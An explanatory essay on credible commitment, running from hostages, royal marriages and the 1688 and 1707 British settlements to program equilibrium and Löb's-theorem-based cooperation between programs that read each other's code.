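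Now suppose Bill first hands over a hostage that is worth *K* to him and that he will lose only if he abuses Rose's trust. Abusing it now brings him 5 − *K*, while honouring it still brings him 3, so he does better to honour it if *K* is more than the 2 he would gain by cheating. Rose can work this out too, so she trusts him and both get 3. Bill gets his hostage back and loses nothing.

In the original cap game, both players choose at once and both are tempted to keep their caps, so both need to give hostages. If keeping one's cap always means losing a hostage worth more than 2, handing the cap over is better whatever the other player does. The result is weaker if a player loses the hostage only by cheating someone who cooperated. Bill and Rose will then swap if each expects the other to cooperate, but both will still keep their caps if each expects the other to keep theirs.

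This reasoning assumes that Rose would act if Bill broke his promise, and that she wouldn't keep the hostage if he honoured it. The second assumption fails if the hostage is useful to her. Suppose the scores are dollars, and Bill and Rose each hand the other a deposit of $10. If Rose keeps both her cap and Bill's deposit, Bill will keep hers. The deposits cancel out, and Rose still has her $5 from cheating. Larger deposits would also cancel out, so swapping equal sums of money cannot make either of them honest.

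More generally, suppose each hostage is worth *K* to the giver and *V* to the holder. A player who cheats and keeps the other's hostage ends up with 5 + *V* − *K*, compared with 3 for being honest. Honesty is therefore better only if *K* exceeds *V* by more than 2. A good hostage is valuable to the giver but of little use to the holder, so a family portrait would work better than cash.

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Credible Commitments* (1983), a paper about business contracts, that a hostage the holder wants for itself gives the holder a motive to keep it. In his example, a king who loves his two daughters equally has to give one as a hostage. The king should offer the less beautiful one, because the other side is less likely to want to keep her.

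A hostage that is worthless to its holder also has a drawback, because it cannot compensate the holder for a loss. Raub compares two ways a new employee might win enough trust for an employer to pay for his training. He could sign a contract to repay part of the cost if he leaves early, which would both discourage him from leaving and compensate the employer if he did. Or he could buy a house near the office, so that leaving would mean the expense and upheaval of another move. The house would also discourage him from leaving, and the employer couldn't take it, but it would not compensate the employer if he left.

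Raub admits that the simple model has an implausible consequence. Bill never expects to lose his hostage, so he should be willing to hand over something of any value, yet real pledges tend to be limited. One reason is that an agreement can fail without anybody cheating. The employee might fall ill, or a king's unruly vassal might break a truce that the king meant to keep. An honest giver therefore risks losing the hostage, which gives him reason to limit its value. Willingness to take that risk can be informative, because someone who expects to break the agreement has more reason to refuse.

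### Why a threat that holders rarely carried out could still matter

In 1152 King Stephen of England granted a truce to John Marshal, a nobleman whose castle he wanted, and took John's second son, William, as security. Friedman describes in *The Hostage Problem* how John used the truce to bring in supplies and hire troops. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had another son, along with the hammer and anvil to forge more. Stephen could not bring himself to kill William, who eventually went home.

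Friedman concludes that Stephen overestimated how much John valued the boy. But John may instead have loved his son and guessed correctly that Stephen was bluffing. An AI system that handed over a copy of itself might be in John's position, since it could make more copies just as John could have more sons.

Stephen's difficulty arose because a hostage is safe to give when the holder has no use for him, and such a holder also has little to gain by carrying out the threat. Killing William would not have won Stephen the castle. It would have ended whatever hold he had over John and made other nobles less willing to give him hostages. The holder therefore also has a commitment problem, because before the breach it wants the giver to believe in a punishment that it will not want to inflict afterwards.

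An uncertain threat can still deter a breach if the giver values the hostage enough. If holders punish only one breach in ten, a giver who breaches loses a tenth of the hostage's value on average. In the cap game, the hostage would then have to be worth more than 20 instead of more than 2. Many kings presumably valued an heir that highly compared with a strip of territory or a castle. So hostages could deter breaches even if few were executed, provided that holders carried out the threat often enough for people to fear it. A giver who was sure that the holder would never act would not be deterred, however valuable the hostage.

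This can't be the whole explanation, because those who gave hostages often broke their agreements. We can't tell from these breaches how many other agreements the hostages helped to preserve, but fear for a child's life often seems not to have been enough. Historians have therefore looked for other roles that hostages played.

One view is that giving a hostage created or strengthened an alliance. Kosto treats hostages as a political institution that operated within elite kinship and alliances in the early Middle Ages. Bennett and Weikert describe many medieval cases as long-term social contracts, unlike the sudden crises that "hostage" now brings to mind. They compare the practice with fostering, in which a boy grew up in another noble household, and with the betrothal of daughters in peace treaties. In Rome, young foreign hostages grew up among senators' sons, and some returned home with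 Roman connections and loyalties.

William Marshal shows how well fostering could work. When he was older, he trained as a knight in the household of his relative Patrick, Earl of Salisbury, this time by choice and under no threat of death. When attackers ambushed and killed the earl, William risked his life fighting them and was seriously wounded. The story comes from a poem written in William's praise, but it illustrates the loyalty that families hoped to create by sending their sons away.

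Hostages also publicised a ruler's submission. Few of a king's subjects would ever see a treaty, but they might see the Scottish princesses travelling with John's court and understand that the king of Scots had submitted. One contributor to Bennett and Weikert's volume argues that early medieval hostages and their families had more to fear from the loss of status and honour than from violence. If so, the giver lost standing before anyone broke the agreement, and the holder could punish a breach without violence by humiliating the hostage further.

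Some hostages served purposes largely unrelated to any promise. *The Lives of Hostages and Their Influence on the Conversion and Acculturation of Livonia* describes how a pope ordered the people of Riga to hand local hostages over to a papal official, partly to help spread Christianity.

These explanations make hostages look more useful than the executions alone would suggest, but they also weaken the evidence that hostages enforced promises. William of Scotland gave his daughters to King John, who was more powerful and could have punished a breach with an army whether or not he held them. In such unequal cases, it's hard to tell how much the hostages contributed to the peace. Among rulers of similar strength, a hostage probably helped most when both sides already wanted the relationship to last. Hostages also didn't provide verified commitment. Stephen couldn't inspect any mechanism that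 would have made John Marshal surrender the castle. He relied on the threat of a punishment that he turned out to be unwilling to inflict.

### Marriage as a more durable tie

A princess who married abroad could serve as a hostage, but her marriage could also tie the two families' futures together. Each ruler might have grandchildren on the other's throne, and harm to those grandchildren would hurt both families. This tie is closer to shared fate than ordinary hostage-holding is, because it matters even if the holder never carries out a threat.

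Monarchs in early modern Europe usually arranged or approved their relatives' marriages and negotiated hard over the terms. Dowries could be as large as the yearly cost of a standing army. The Habsburgs, who ruled Austria, were especially good at arranging useful marriages. Maximilian I gained control of territories in the Low Countries by marrying Mary of Burgundy in 1477. He then married his son to a Spanish princess to win an ally against France. He also married his grandchildren into the ruling family of Hungary and Bohemia to ease tensions on his eastern borders.

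Wives could also keep their families informed. Catherine, a daughter of the Habsburg ruler Ferdinand, was married to the king of Poland and regularly reported to her father on her husband's dealings with Muscovy. Such reports may have eased the problem of private information that Fearon described, by making it harder for either side to mislead the other.

Sometimes a series of marriages and deaths left one person with two crowns, an arrangement called a personal union. Two countries under the same ruler could hardly fight each other, although in 1848 Franz Joseph, as Emperor of Austria, arguably declared war on himself as King of Hungary while putting down a revolution. A personal union could end when the two countries' inheritance laws pointed to different heirs, as happened with Britain and Hanover. Those who wanted a firmer union could write guarantees into its constitution.

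In 1516 the humanist Erasmus warned that peace made through royal marriages could not last, because the bond would break as soon as the husband or wife died. He also thought that such marriages caused wars, because they gave rulers claims to one another's thrones. An heir to two kingdoms might unite them peacefully, but a cousin with a rival claim to one of them might fight for it.

### Measuring whether marriages kept the peace

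In *A Network of Thrones*, Benzell and Cooke (2021) used Erasmus's first objection to test whether family ties prevented wars. They combined royal family trees with records of wars between Europe's Christian monarchies from 1495 to 1918. An earlier version, their 2018 working paper, covers 865 pairs of countries, about 4 per cent of which were at war with each other in an average year. Austria and France were at war in a quarter of the 363 years in which the data include both.

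Benzell and Cooke measured how closely two rulers were connected by counting the steps between them through living relatives. Each step goes from one person to a parent, child, sibling or spouse, and closeness is one divided by the number of steps. If one ruler's daughter is married to another ruler's son, the two rulers are three steps apart and their closeness is one third. Rulers who can't be linked through living relatives have a closeness of zero.

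A simple comparison found no consistent relationship between closeness and war. Marriages may still have had an effect, because rulers often arranged them with the families they were most likely to fight. Similarly, people who take a heart medicine may have more heart attacks than people who don't, even if the medicine works.

Benzell and Cooke therefore looked at what happened when relatives died. They identified 274 people whose deaths removed a link in the shortest chain of relatives between two rulers. They left out 12 whose deaths might have been political, including seven who were assassinated. Where they could find a cause of death, most of the others had died of old age, illness or childbirth. Such deaths weakened the tie between two rulers for reasons probably unrelated to how much the rulers wanted to fight.

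A typical death lengthened the chain from about four steps to five. It raised the yearly chance of war between the two countries, usually 4 per cent, by 1.65 percentage points, give or take 0.8. Wars became more likely to start and took longer to end. The risk stayed high for about eight years, roughly as long as the families took to rebuild their ties.

The working paper estimates that if two rulers were connected only by their children's marriage, losing this tie would raise the yearly chance of war between them by 9.2 percentage points. The American Economic Association's *Family ties* (2021), a summary of the published paper, gives 9.5. Both figures depend on extrapolation, because losing the tie would reduce closeness by a third, more than five times the effect of a typical death in the data.

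Several checks support the idea that the ties themselves mattered. When a ruler lost a close relative who was not an important link between rulers, war did not become more likely, so grief or disruption at court is unlikely to explain the result. Benzell and Cooke also generated 10,000 sets of imaginary deaths, and none produced as strong an effect as the real deaths.

Other checks leave more room for doubt. When Benzell and Cooke ignored the deaths of reigning monarchs, the estimated effect fell by almost half, though it was still statistically significant, so some of the original effect may have come from vacant thrones. War was also somewhat more common just before the deaths that broke important links. Benzell and Cooke offer two plausible but unproven explanations: dying relatives may already have been too ill to act as go-betweens, or historians may have dated some wars from earlier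 skirmishes.

The study also measures the effect of losing a tie, which may differ from the effect of making one. Benzell and Cooke tried to study new marriages by looking at rulers whose firstborn children were of opposite sexes, but there were too few marriages between princes and princesses for a clear result.

They found some support for Erasmus's other objection. Two rulers who shared a grandparent were about 2 percentage points more likely to be at war in a given year than unrelated rulers, although this difference could be due to chance. Shared ancestry binds an animal's cells together, but it could give two monarchs a claim to the same throne.

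### What the family ties actually did

Benzell and Cooke suggest several ways living relatives might have prevented wars. Rulers may have trusted their in-laws more, hesitated to harm a shared relative, or hoped that their descendants would inherit the other country. Relatives could also carry messages, and a bride at a foreign court could serve as a hostage. According to the American Economic Association's summary, it is unclear whether concern for relatives was the most important reason.

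One result suggests that providing hostages was not the main function of the family ties. Benzell and Cooke repeated their analysis using only the deaths of people who died outside both countries and belonged to neither ruling family, and the estimated effect became larger. Such people were unlikely to have been hostages at either court, but they could have carried messages between the rulers or brought them together. The effect was also weaker after 1800, when professional diplomats were taking over much of the work of communication. But monarchs were losing power in the same period, so the weaker effect doesn't show which function of the family ties mattered most.

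Wars between European monarchies became much less common from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century, while family ties between them became much more common. Benzell and Cooke estimate that these ties account for about 48 per cent of the decline in wars, which they call a rough approximation. The estimate also leaves out the possibility that a tie could keep two rulers from fighting each other but draw one into the other's war with somebody else.

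Family ties may have helped spread the Thirty Years War. It began in 1618 with a Protestant revolt against the Habsburgs in Bohemia, and the rebels chose Frederick V of the Palatinate as their king. His father-in-law was King James I of England, his brother-in-law ruled Brandenburg, and an uncle by marriage was king of Denmark. All their countries eventually joined the war, and Philip III of Spain reluctantly supported his Habsburg cousins on the other side. By then, Catholic and Protestant royal families very rarely intermarried, so family ties were much stronger within the two camps than between them. Counting only how often related rulers fought each other would miss the harm done when family ties draw other rulers into a war.

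### The cousins who went to war in 1914

More than 95 per cent of monarch pairs in Benzell and Cooke's data had living family ties in the 1910s, compared with 11 per cent in the 1580s. George V of Britain and Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany were both grandsons of Queen Victoria, and Tsar Nicholas II of Russia had married one of her granddaughters. On the eve of the First World War, Wilhelm and Nicholas exchanged telegrams signed "Willy" and "Nicky", trying to stop the crisis from escalating. While signing the mobilisation order, Wilhelm complained that George and Nicholas had betrayed him and said his grandmother would never have allowed it.

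The First World War broke out when royal families were more closely connected than ever. One war cannot refute a finding about how often wars happen, but this one was exceptionally destructive. Benzell and Cooke blame the distrust that had grown between Wilhelm and Nicholas since Victoria's death in 1901. They also point out that monarchs had less power by then. In 1816, 11 of the 16 monarchies for which they have data gave their rulers unlimited authority, but only two did in 1900. This helps explain why George could do little, but it is less convincing for Wilhelm and Nicholas, who still had a large say in whether their countries fought.

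When nearly all rulers are related, kinship also gives a ruler little guidance about whom to support. George had family ties to both Wilhelm and Nicholas, so he could not have used family loyalty to choose a side.

The commitment problem that Fearon saw in Germany's fear of a stronger Russia would have remained even if the cousins Wilhelm and Nicholas had trusted each other completely. Nicholas could reassure Wilhelm about his intentions that week, but he could not guarantee how a stronger Russia would behave ten years later. The two men also had no common heir to both empires.

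## Institutions that enforce a union after it is made

Marriages and hostages depended on particular people, so a death could end their effect. A union may last longer if its members set up a common authority, such as a court or a parliament, that punishes anyone who breaks the terms, even after the founders have died.

In the cap game, Bill and Rose could appoint a judge who fines anyone who keeps their own cap. Bill never gains more than 2 points by keeping his cap, so a fine of 3 points makes handing it over the better choice whatever Rose does. The same is true for Rose, so neither has to trust the other.

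But Bill and Rose both have to trust the judge. A judge strong enough to collect 3 points from a cheat can also collect them from an honest player, or change the rules next year to favour Rose. They have replaced a commitment problem between themselves with one between them and the judge. Weakening the judge doesn't solve it, because a judge who can't collect an unfair fine probably can't collect a fair one either.

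### How lenders came to trust the English Crown

Seventeenth-century English kings enforced contracts between their subjects but broke their own. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe a loan of nearly £100,000 that James I raised in London in 1617, at 10 per cent for one year. After a year he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 per cent without asking the lenders, and repaid the money only in 1628. James also sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number. He then sold more than that, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

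A king who cheats his lenders will find it harder to borrow again, but this restrains him only if he cares enough about the future. A king who might lose his throne in this year's war has little reason to worry about next year's loans. Kings also needed money most during wars, so their concern for reputation tended to fail just when lenders most depended on it.

Laws alone didn't restrain the Crown either. In 1624 Parliament banned the sale of monopolies over existing trades, but the king could get around the ban by issuing his own proclamations and dismissing judges who ruled against him. If the ordinary courts still resisted, the Star Chamber, a royal court that also had legislative and executive powers, could overrule them.

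Parliament changed this after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which James II lost the throne to William of Orange and his wife Mary. The Crown then needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and Parliament could audit what the Crown spent. Judges kept their posts unless a court convicted them of a crime or both Houses voted to remove them. When the government wanted a large loan in 1694, it invited the lenders to form the Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, and the government would have lost its main way to borrow.

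North and Weingast argue that this settlement enforced itself because each side did better by keeping it. The king's opponents had already overthrown Charles I and James II, so they could credibly threaten to do it again. In return for its new powers, Parliament gave William enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France, which removed much of his reason to cheat.

Lenders then supplied far more money, and at falling rates. In 1688 the English government owed about £1 million and paid between 6 and 30 per cent for short loans, while Holland borrowed long term at 4 per cent. By 1697 the English government owed nearly £17 million, about 40 per cent of a year's national output. Its first long-term loans, in the early 1690s, cost 14 per cent. The rate fell to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade and to 3 per cent in the 1730s. North and Weingast argue that lenders would not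 have supplied so much more money at lower rates unless they thought default had become much less likely.

The timing supports North and Weingast, but Parliament also voted new taxes to cover the interest on each long-term loan, and a government with more revenue is a safer borrower even if its promises are no more binding. North and Weingast count the taxes as part of the settlement, so their figures can't separate the effect of the taxes from that of the new constitution. Lenders still charged 14 per cent five years after the Revolution, so the new constitution did not reassure them immediately. North and Weingast also concede that nobody has the evidence to work out what would have happened if the Stuart kings had won.

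### Why Parliament did not behave like the king

A Parliament that could overrule the king could presumably also rob people as he had, and North and Weingast don't think its members were any more virtuous. But they think it was harder for Parliament to favour one group at the expense of another, because several bodies had to agree. Only the Crown could propose spending, only the Commons could grant the money, and the Lords had to assent. The courts were independent of all three.

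Other circumstances helped. Parliament's side had dismantled the Crown's machinery for regulating trade in 1641, and many people had reason to oppose rebuilding it. The Whigs, the party that dominated the new regime, drew support from merchants who wanted the government to leave their business and the courts alone.

These protections worked best for people whose representative could block a measure. Property owners had many representatives in Parliament, but most of the population could not vote. A group with a few representatives and no veto would have been less protected than property owners but more protected than people without a vote.

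The balance also didn't last. According to North and Weingast, the designers of the settlement worried much more about restraining the Crown than about protecting it from Parliament. In the later eighteenth century, after Scotland had joined the union, the Crown lost power and Parliament lost one of the main checks on its own behaviour.

### Resisting a breach that hurts somebody else

Separate bodies restrain a ruler only if they will act against him, and an attack on one of them may not hurt the others. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In his game, a ruler decides whether to break the terms, and two groups then decide whether to resist. The ruler fails, and loses power, only if both resist.

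Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose farmers and merchants each earn 10 a year, and the ruler tries to take 4 from the farmers. Resisting costs a group 1. The table gives the farmers' payoff first:

| | Merchants resist | Merchants stay out |
|---|---|---|
| **Farmers resist** | 9, 9 | 5, 10 |
| **Farmers give in** | 6, 9 | 6, 10 |

The merchants get 10 by staying out and 9 by resisting, whatever the farmers do. The farmers can see this, so they give in and keep 6, because resisting alone would leave them with 5. The ruler gains 4, though the two groups together could have stopped him.

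If he instead takes 4 from both groups, each gets 9 if both resist and 6 if both give in, while a group that resists alone gets 5. Whether both resist or both give in, neither group gains by switching alone. Which outcome occurs depends on what each group expects the other to do.

The merchants have more reason to help the farmers if the game is repeated. Suppose that if they stay out, the groups will never help each other again, and the ruler will take 4 from each group every year. Staying out saves the merchants 1 this year and costs them 4 in every later year. They do better by helping if they value next year more than a fifth as much as this one. A ruler who expects them to help will leave both groups alone.

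He can also try to buy the merchants off. If he gives them 1 of the 4 he takes from the farmers each year, and they trust him to continue, they get 11 a year by staying out, which is more than they could ever get by helping the farmers. Weingast emphasises that citizens find it hard to overcome such asymmetries without some central means of coordinating.

In the 1680s the Crown issued new charters to English boroughs to keep the Whigs out of Parliament, and only one of the 104 members elected from those boroughs was a Whig. The Whigs' rivals, the Tories, mostly supported the king, James II. But according to North and Weingast, James turned on his own supporters too between 1686 and 1688, and the two parties joined to remove him. He might have kept his throne if he had gone on rewarding the Tories.

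To resist together, the groups also need to agree on what counts as a breach. If the merchants think the farmers owe the tax, they won't see a reason to resist. After 1688 the Declaration of Rights listed what a king must not do, which made it easier for Whigs and Tories to agree on when he had broken the rules. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundations of the Rule of Law*, extend this idea to the officials who carry out a ruler's orders. An official may be willing to refuse an illegal order only if he expects his colleagues to refuse too. A law can give him that expectation if everybody knows it and knows that the others do.

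A ruler can gain from making himself easier to overthrow. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, considers a leader who needs supporters to fight for him now in return for rewards after he wins. He will then be tempted to withhold them, and if he can cheat his supporters one at a time, few will join him. He can recruit more if he gathers them in a court where they can hear each other's complaints and overthrow him together.

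### The terms of 1707

England and Scotland had shared a monarch since 1603 but kept separate parliaments. In 1707 they merged into the Kingdom of Great Britain, with a single Parliament at Westminster. Many Scots preferred a looser union that kept their own Parliament, but the English negotiators insisted on one legislature. Scotland gained free trade with England and its colonies.

The Scots tried to protect what they cared about most by writing safeguards into the terms of union. An act passed alongside the treaty preserved the Church of Scotland as Presbyterian, without bishops, "in all time coming" and made this a fundamental condition of the union. The treaty required the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, to remain in Scotland for ever, and barred the courts in Westminster Hall from hearing Scottish cases. It allowed Parliament to change Scottish private law only for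 the "evident utility" of people in Scotland.

Scotland also received a lump sum of £398,085 10s, called the Equivalent, to compensate Scots for paying taxes that would help service England's much larger debts. Much of it went to investors in the Company of Scotland, who had lost their money in a failed colony at Darien in Panama. Some of those investors sat in the Scottish Parliament that approved the treaty, so critics called the payment a bribe. It was safer than the guarantees in one respect, because a later Parliament could not easily take back money already paid out. But the money reached Edinburgh three months after the union took effect, when the Scots had already given up their Parliament.

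Scotland got 45 of the 558 seats in the House of Commons, or 8 per cent, though it had perhaps 15 per cent of Britain's population. Even if all 45 Scottish members voted together, they needed another 235 votes for a majority. Scotland also had 16 elected peers in the House of Lords. Scottish members and peers could vote on changes to the union's terms, but could not block them on their own.

The Scottish Parliament, which had agreed the terms, no longer existed and so could not object to a breach. The English Parliament had also legally ceased to exist, but its members continued in the new one without a general election.

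### What became of the guarantees

Parliament altered several of the terms within a few decades:

| Term in 1707 | What happened later |
|---|---|
| The Presbyterian church settlement would not change | Parliament restored landowners' right to nominate ministers in 1712 and abolished it in 1874 |
| The Court of Session would remain in Scotland | It still sits in Edinburgh, but the House of Lords began hearing appeals from it soon after the union |
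| Scotland would pay no malt tax during the war then being fought | Parliament voted the tax in 1713, before it had made peace with Spain |
| Landowners would keep their hereditary courts | Parliament abolished most of them in 1747 and paid compensation |
| Scotland would have 45 members in the Commons | Parliament raised the number to 53 in 1832 |

The best-known dispute is over the Patronage Act, which became law in 1712 but is dated 1711, when the parliamentary session began. Before 1690, a landowner or the Crown usually chose the minister of a Scottish parish. The Scottish Parliament abolished this right in 1690 and had local landowners and church elders propose a minister to the congregation instead. That was the law when the union guaranteed the church settlement, so many Presbyterians regarded the Patronage Act, which restored the old right, as a plain breach of the guarantee. Its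 supporters replied that patronage was a property right and that the act left the government of the church alone.

Presbyterian ministers had few allies who would resist on their behalf. English members lost nothing under the Act, some Scottish landowners regained a valuable right, and some Scottish Tories in Parliament supported the bill. In Weingast's terms, the breach hurt one group, left another unaffected and rewarded a third. The church protested for decades without success. In 1843 more than a third of its ministers left to form the Free Church of Scotland, largely because of patronage.

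The malt tax was a breach that offended more people. In June 1713, Scottish peers responded by moving in the House of Lords to dissolve the union. English Whigs, then in opposition, supported the motion to embarrass the government, and it failed by only four votes. The government then made little effort to collect the tax until 1725, when it imposed a lower rate, which caused riots in Glasgow.

### What the court said in 1953

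In *MacCormick v Lord Advocate*, the Court of Session considered whether judges could enforce the terms if politicians would not. *A British Common Law?* (Taylor, 2025) recounts that John MacCormick and Ian Hamilton objected to the new queen's title, "Elizabeth the Second". They argued that it contradicted Article I of the treaty, which created Great Britain, because the first Elizabeth had ruled England but never Scotland and had died before the new kingdom existed.

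They lost because the judges held that they had no standing to sue and that Article I had nothing to do with how monarchs number themselves. But Lord Cooper, Scotland's most senior judge, also questioned whether Parliament could do whatever it liked with the treaty. vLex's *MacCormick v Lord Advocate*, a summary from the law reports, records his view that unlimited parliamentary sovereignty was an English principle with no counterpart in Scottish constitutional law. A blog post, *MacCormick v Lord Advocate (1953)* (2013), reproduces his reasoning. The union had ended both old parliaments and created a new one, so he could not see why the new one should have all the characteristics of the English Parliament and none of the Scottish. He rejected the idea that England had merely admitted some Scottish members in 1707.

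Cooper was right about the legal form of the union, but in practice the new Parliament met in the old English building, with the old English members and procedures, and behaved much as before. He also did not explain which Scottish principle would replace parliamentary sovereignty.

More importantly for enforcement, he treated the limits on Parliament's power as a separate question from whether a court could enforce them. He knew of no authority for a British court to decide whether a government act of this kind complied with the treaty. The court left open whether it could act if a statute breached certain fundamental terms, such as those protecting the court itself. His remarks about sovereignty were not needed to decide the case, so they don't bind later judges. Around 1990, a taxpayer argued that the poll tax, which Parliament had introduced in Scotland a year before England, breached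 the treaty. The court again declined to settle the question.

The historian Colin Kidd points out that the Treaty of Union created the British state and so is arguably its fundamental law, yet under the doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty no fundamental law constrains Parliament. Unless a court refuses to apply a statute because it breaches the treaty, Parliament can in practice change the terms of the union.

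### Why the union lasted anyway

The union has lasted for more than three centuries, although Parliament broke or rewrote some of its terms within a few years. The guarantees may not have mattered much, or they may have mattered for reasons other than legal enforcement. Ministers and lawyers were influential in Scotland, and many of them might have opposed the treaty without the guarantees. A later government that wanted to abolish the Court of Session would also have known that it was breaking a famous promise.

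Historians mostly attribute the union's survival to what the two countries came to share. Linda Colley emphasises Protestantism, repeated wars against Catholic France, and the profits of trade and empire, in which Scots took a large part. These are forms of shared fate. A French victory would have hurt people in both Edinburgh and London, and Scottish merchants in Jamaica depended on the same navy as English ones. Economic benefits alone can't explain why the union survived its early years, because few Scots had seen much improvement by the 1720s.

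Others, including the sociologist Lindsay Paterson, stress that Scots still largely ran their own church, courts, schools and local government. The eighteenth-century state had few officials who could interfere. The government's army also helped preserve the union by defeating the Jacobite risings of 1715 and 1745, which sought to restore the heirs of James II.

Parliament's power to rewrite the terms of the union could also help Scotland. Strict enforcement of the original terms would have kept the hereditary courts and limited Scotland to 45 seats. Parliament used the same power to abolish patronage in 1874 and to create a new Scottish Parliament in 1998. Making a union's terms impossible to amend protects the weaker member from bad changes, but it also preserves any mistakes in the original terms.

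The union with Ireland makes the Scottish case look less reassuring. The terms of 1800 united the Protestant churches of England and Ireland for ever and called this an essential part of the union, but Parliament ended the arrangement by an act of 1869. Most Irish people were Catholic and welcomed the change, so it didn't drive Ireland out. But concessions of this kind didn't keep Ireland in either, and most of it left in 1922, after a war. The same Parliament governed both unions and could change the terms of either, so the difference in outcome probably depended more on how far people on each side shared religion, wealth and political influence.

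Scotland can still leave the United Kingdom, but not unilaterally. Its voters rejected independence by 55 per cent to 45 in a 2014 referendum held with Westminster's agreement. In 2022 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Scottish Parliament could not legislate for another referendum without Westminster's consent.

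## Cooperating on the strength of a partner's code

The Scots who negotiated the union of 1707 could read every guarantee in the treaty, but they could not tell from it what a later Parliament would do. The text of a computer program, by contrast, determines what the program does. If Rose can read the program that will decide for Bill, she can work out its decision before she settles on her own. She also has to know that the program she reads is the one that will run, which is hard to establish.

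### A game between programs

Suppose Bill and Rose each write a program that reads the other's program and then decides whether to hand over its writer's cap. Neither can interfere once both programs are submitted, and the scores are the same as before. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such games and defined a *program equilibrium* as a set of programs, each able to read the others, in which no player can gain by being the only one to switch programs.

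In the original game, Bill did best to keep his cap because his choice could not affect Rose's. Now Rose's program reads Bill's, so if he replaces an honest program with a cheating one, hers can respond by keeping her cap. Cheating can therefore be unprofitable even if the two never meet again. King Stephen's threat against William Marshal failed because Stephen still had to decide, after the breach, whether to carry it out. Rose's program already contains her response, so she has no such decision to make. The two programs remain separate, although some writers think AI systems able to read each other this well could get the same result by merging.

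Reading a partner's code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If Rose submits a program that always keeps her cap, Bill can do no better than keep his. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if each player picks a definite action in a Nash equilibrium of the original game, programs that always take those actions form a program equilibrium.

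### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot. If Bill and Rose both submit it, they swap caps and get 3 each. If Bill switches to any other program, Rose's program keeps her cap, and he gets 1 by keeping his or 0 by handing it over. The same is true for Rose, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

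CliqueBot needs access to its own text but can't store a full copy of itself, so it reconstructs the text with a technique called quining. The program stores a description of the rest of its code and uses it twice, once to write out that code and once to write out the description. The idea behind CliqueBot is older than Tennenholtz's paper. Barasz and colleagues found it in earlier work by Howard and McAfee, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also credits the economist Ariel Rubinstein.

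The same method can hold players to lopsided deals. Suppose Bill and Rose submit the same program, which always hands over Bill's cap and hands over Rose's half the time, but keeps its player's cap if the other program's text is different. Bill averages 1.5 and Rose averages 4. Bill can't gain by submitting a different program, because he would then get at most 1. Programs that read each other can enforce many deals, but Bill and Rose still have to agree on one, which is the bargaining problem that Fearon separated from enforcement.

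CliqueBot is also brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the original program would defect against a copy with an added comment, even though the comment doesn't change how the code runs. Two companies that wrote the same policy in different programming languages would never cooperate. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but would have to choose them in advance.

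Bill's program could instead run Rose's program to see what it does. But if hers does the same, each starts a copy of the other, which starts another copy, and neither finishes. In 2019 the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution that uses chance. Suppose each program hands over its cap outright one time in twenty, and otherwise runs the other program and copies the result. The chain of simulations then ends after twenty programs on average, always with a cap handed over, and each earlier program copies that choice. Against such a program, one that always keeps its cap gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating.

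### Cooperating on a proof

Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead of simulation. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can assign a number to every program and proof, so a claim about what a program does can be stated as a claim about numbers.

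This form of FairBot can search for proofs of any length, which no real computer could do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version with a length limit, called DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It goes through every string of up to *k* characters in alphabetical order, checking whether any is a valid proof that its partner will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The limit matters even in easy cases. A proof that an always-defecting program will defect doesn't fit into 10 characters, but Critch and colleagues are confident that it fits into a billion, or about 200,000 pages.

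Nobody can cheat these programs if the proof system proves only true statements. DUPOC hands over its cap only after finding a proof that its partner will do the same, so it can never end up with 0. No such proof exists for a program that always keeps its cap, so DUPOC keeps its own against it.

The outcome is harder to see when DUPOC meets a copy of itself. Bill's and Rose's programs each cooperate only if they find a proof that the other will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with this rule. Many people expect both programs to defect, because Bill's seems to need a proof that Rose's can prove that Bill's can prove something, and so on without end.

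The programs can't wait on each other forever, because neither runs the other or needs its answer, and each search ends when the strings run out. The outcome therefore depends only on whether a short enough proof exists. A result the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that one does when *k* is large enough.

### Löb's theorem and why the two programs cooperate

*Löb's theorem* applies to any formal system that includes Peano Arithmetic. If the system proves "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" for some statement φ, then it also proves φ. This is surprising because one might expect a sensible system to prove this implication for every φ, including statements it can't prove.

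To apply the theorem, we write A for "Bill's program cooperates with Rose's" and B for "Rose's program cooperates with Bill's", ignoring the length limit for now.

1. Bill's program cooperates if B has a proof. So if B has a proof, A is true.
2. Rose's program cooperates if A has a proof. So if A has a proof, B is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" also provides a proof of A and a proof of B. So if "A and B" has a proof, then A and B are both true.
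4. The first three steps follow from the text of the programs, and Peano Arithmetic can prove them. It therefore proves "if 'A and B' has a proof, then A and B are true". By Löb's theorem, it also proves "A and B".
5. Each program finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

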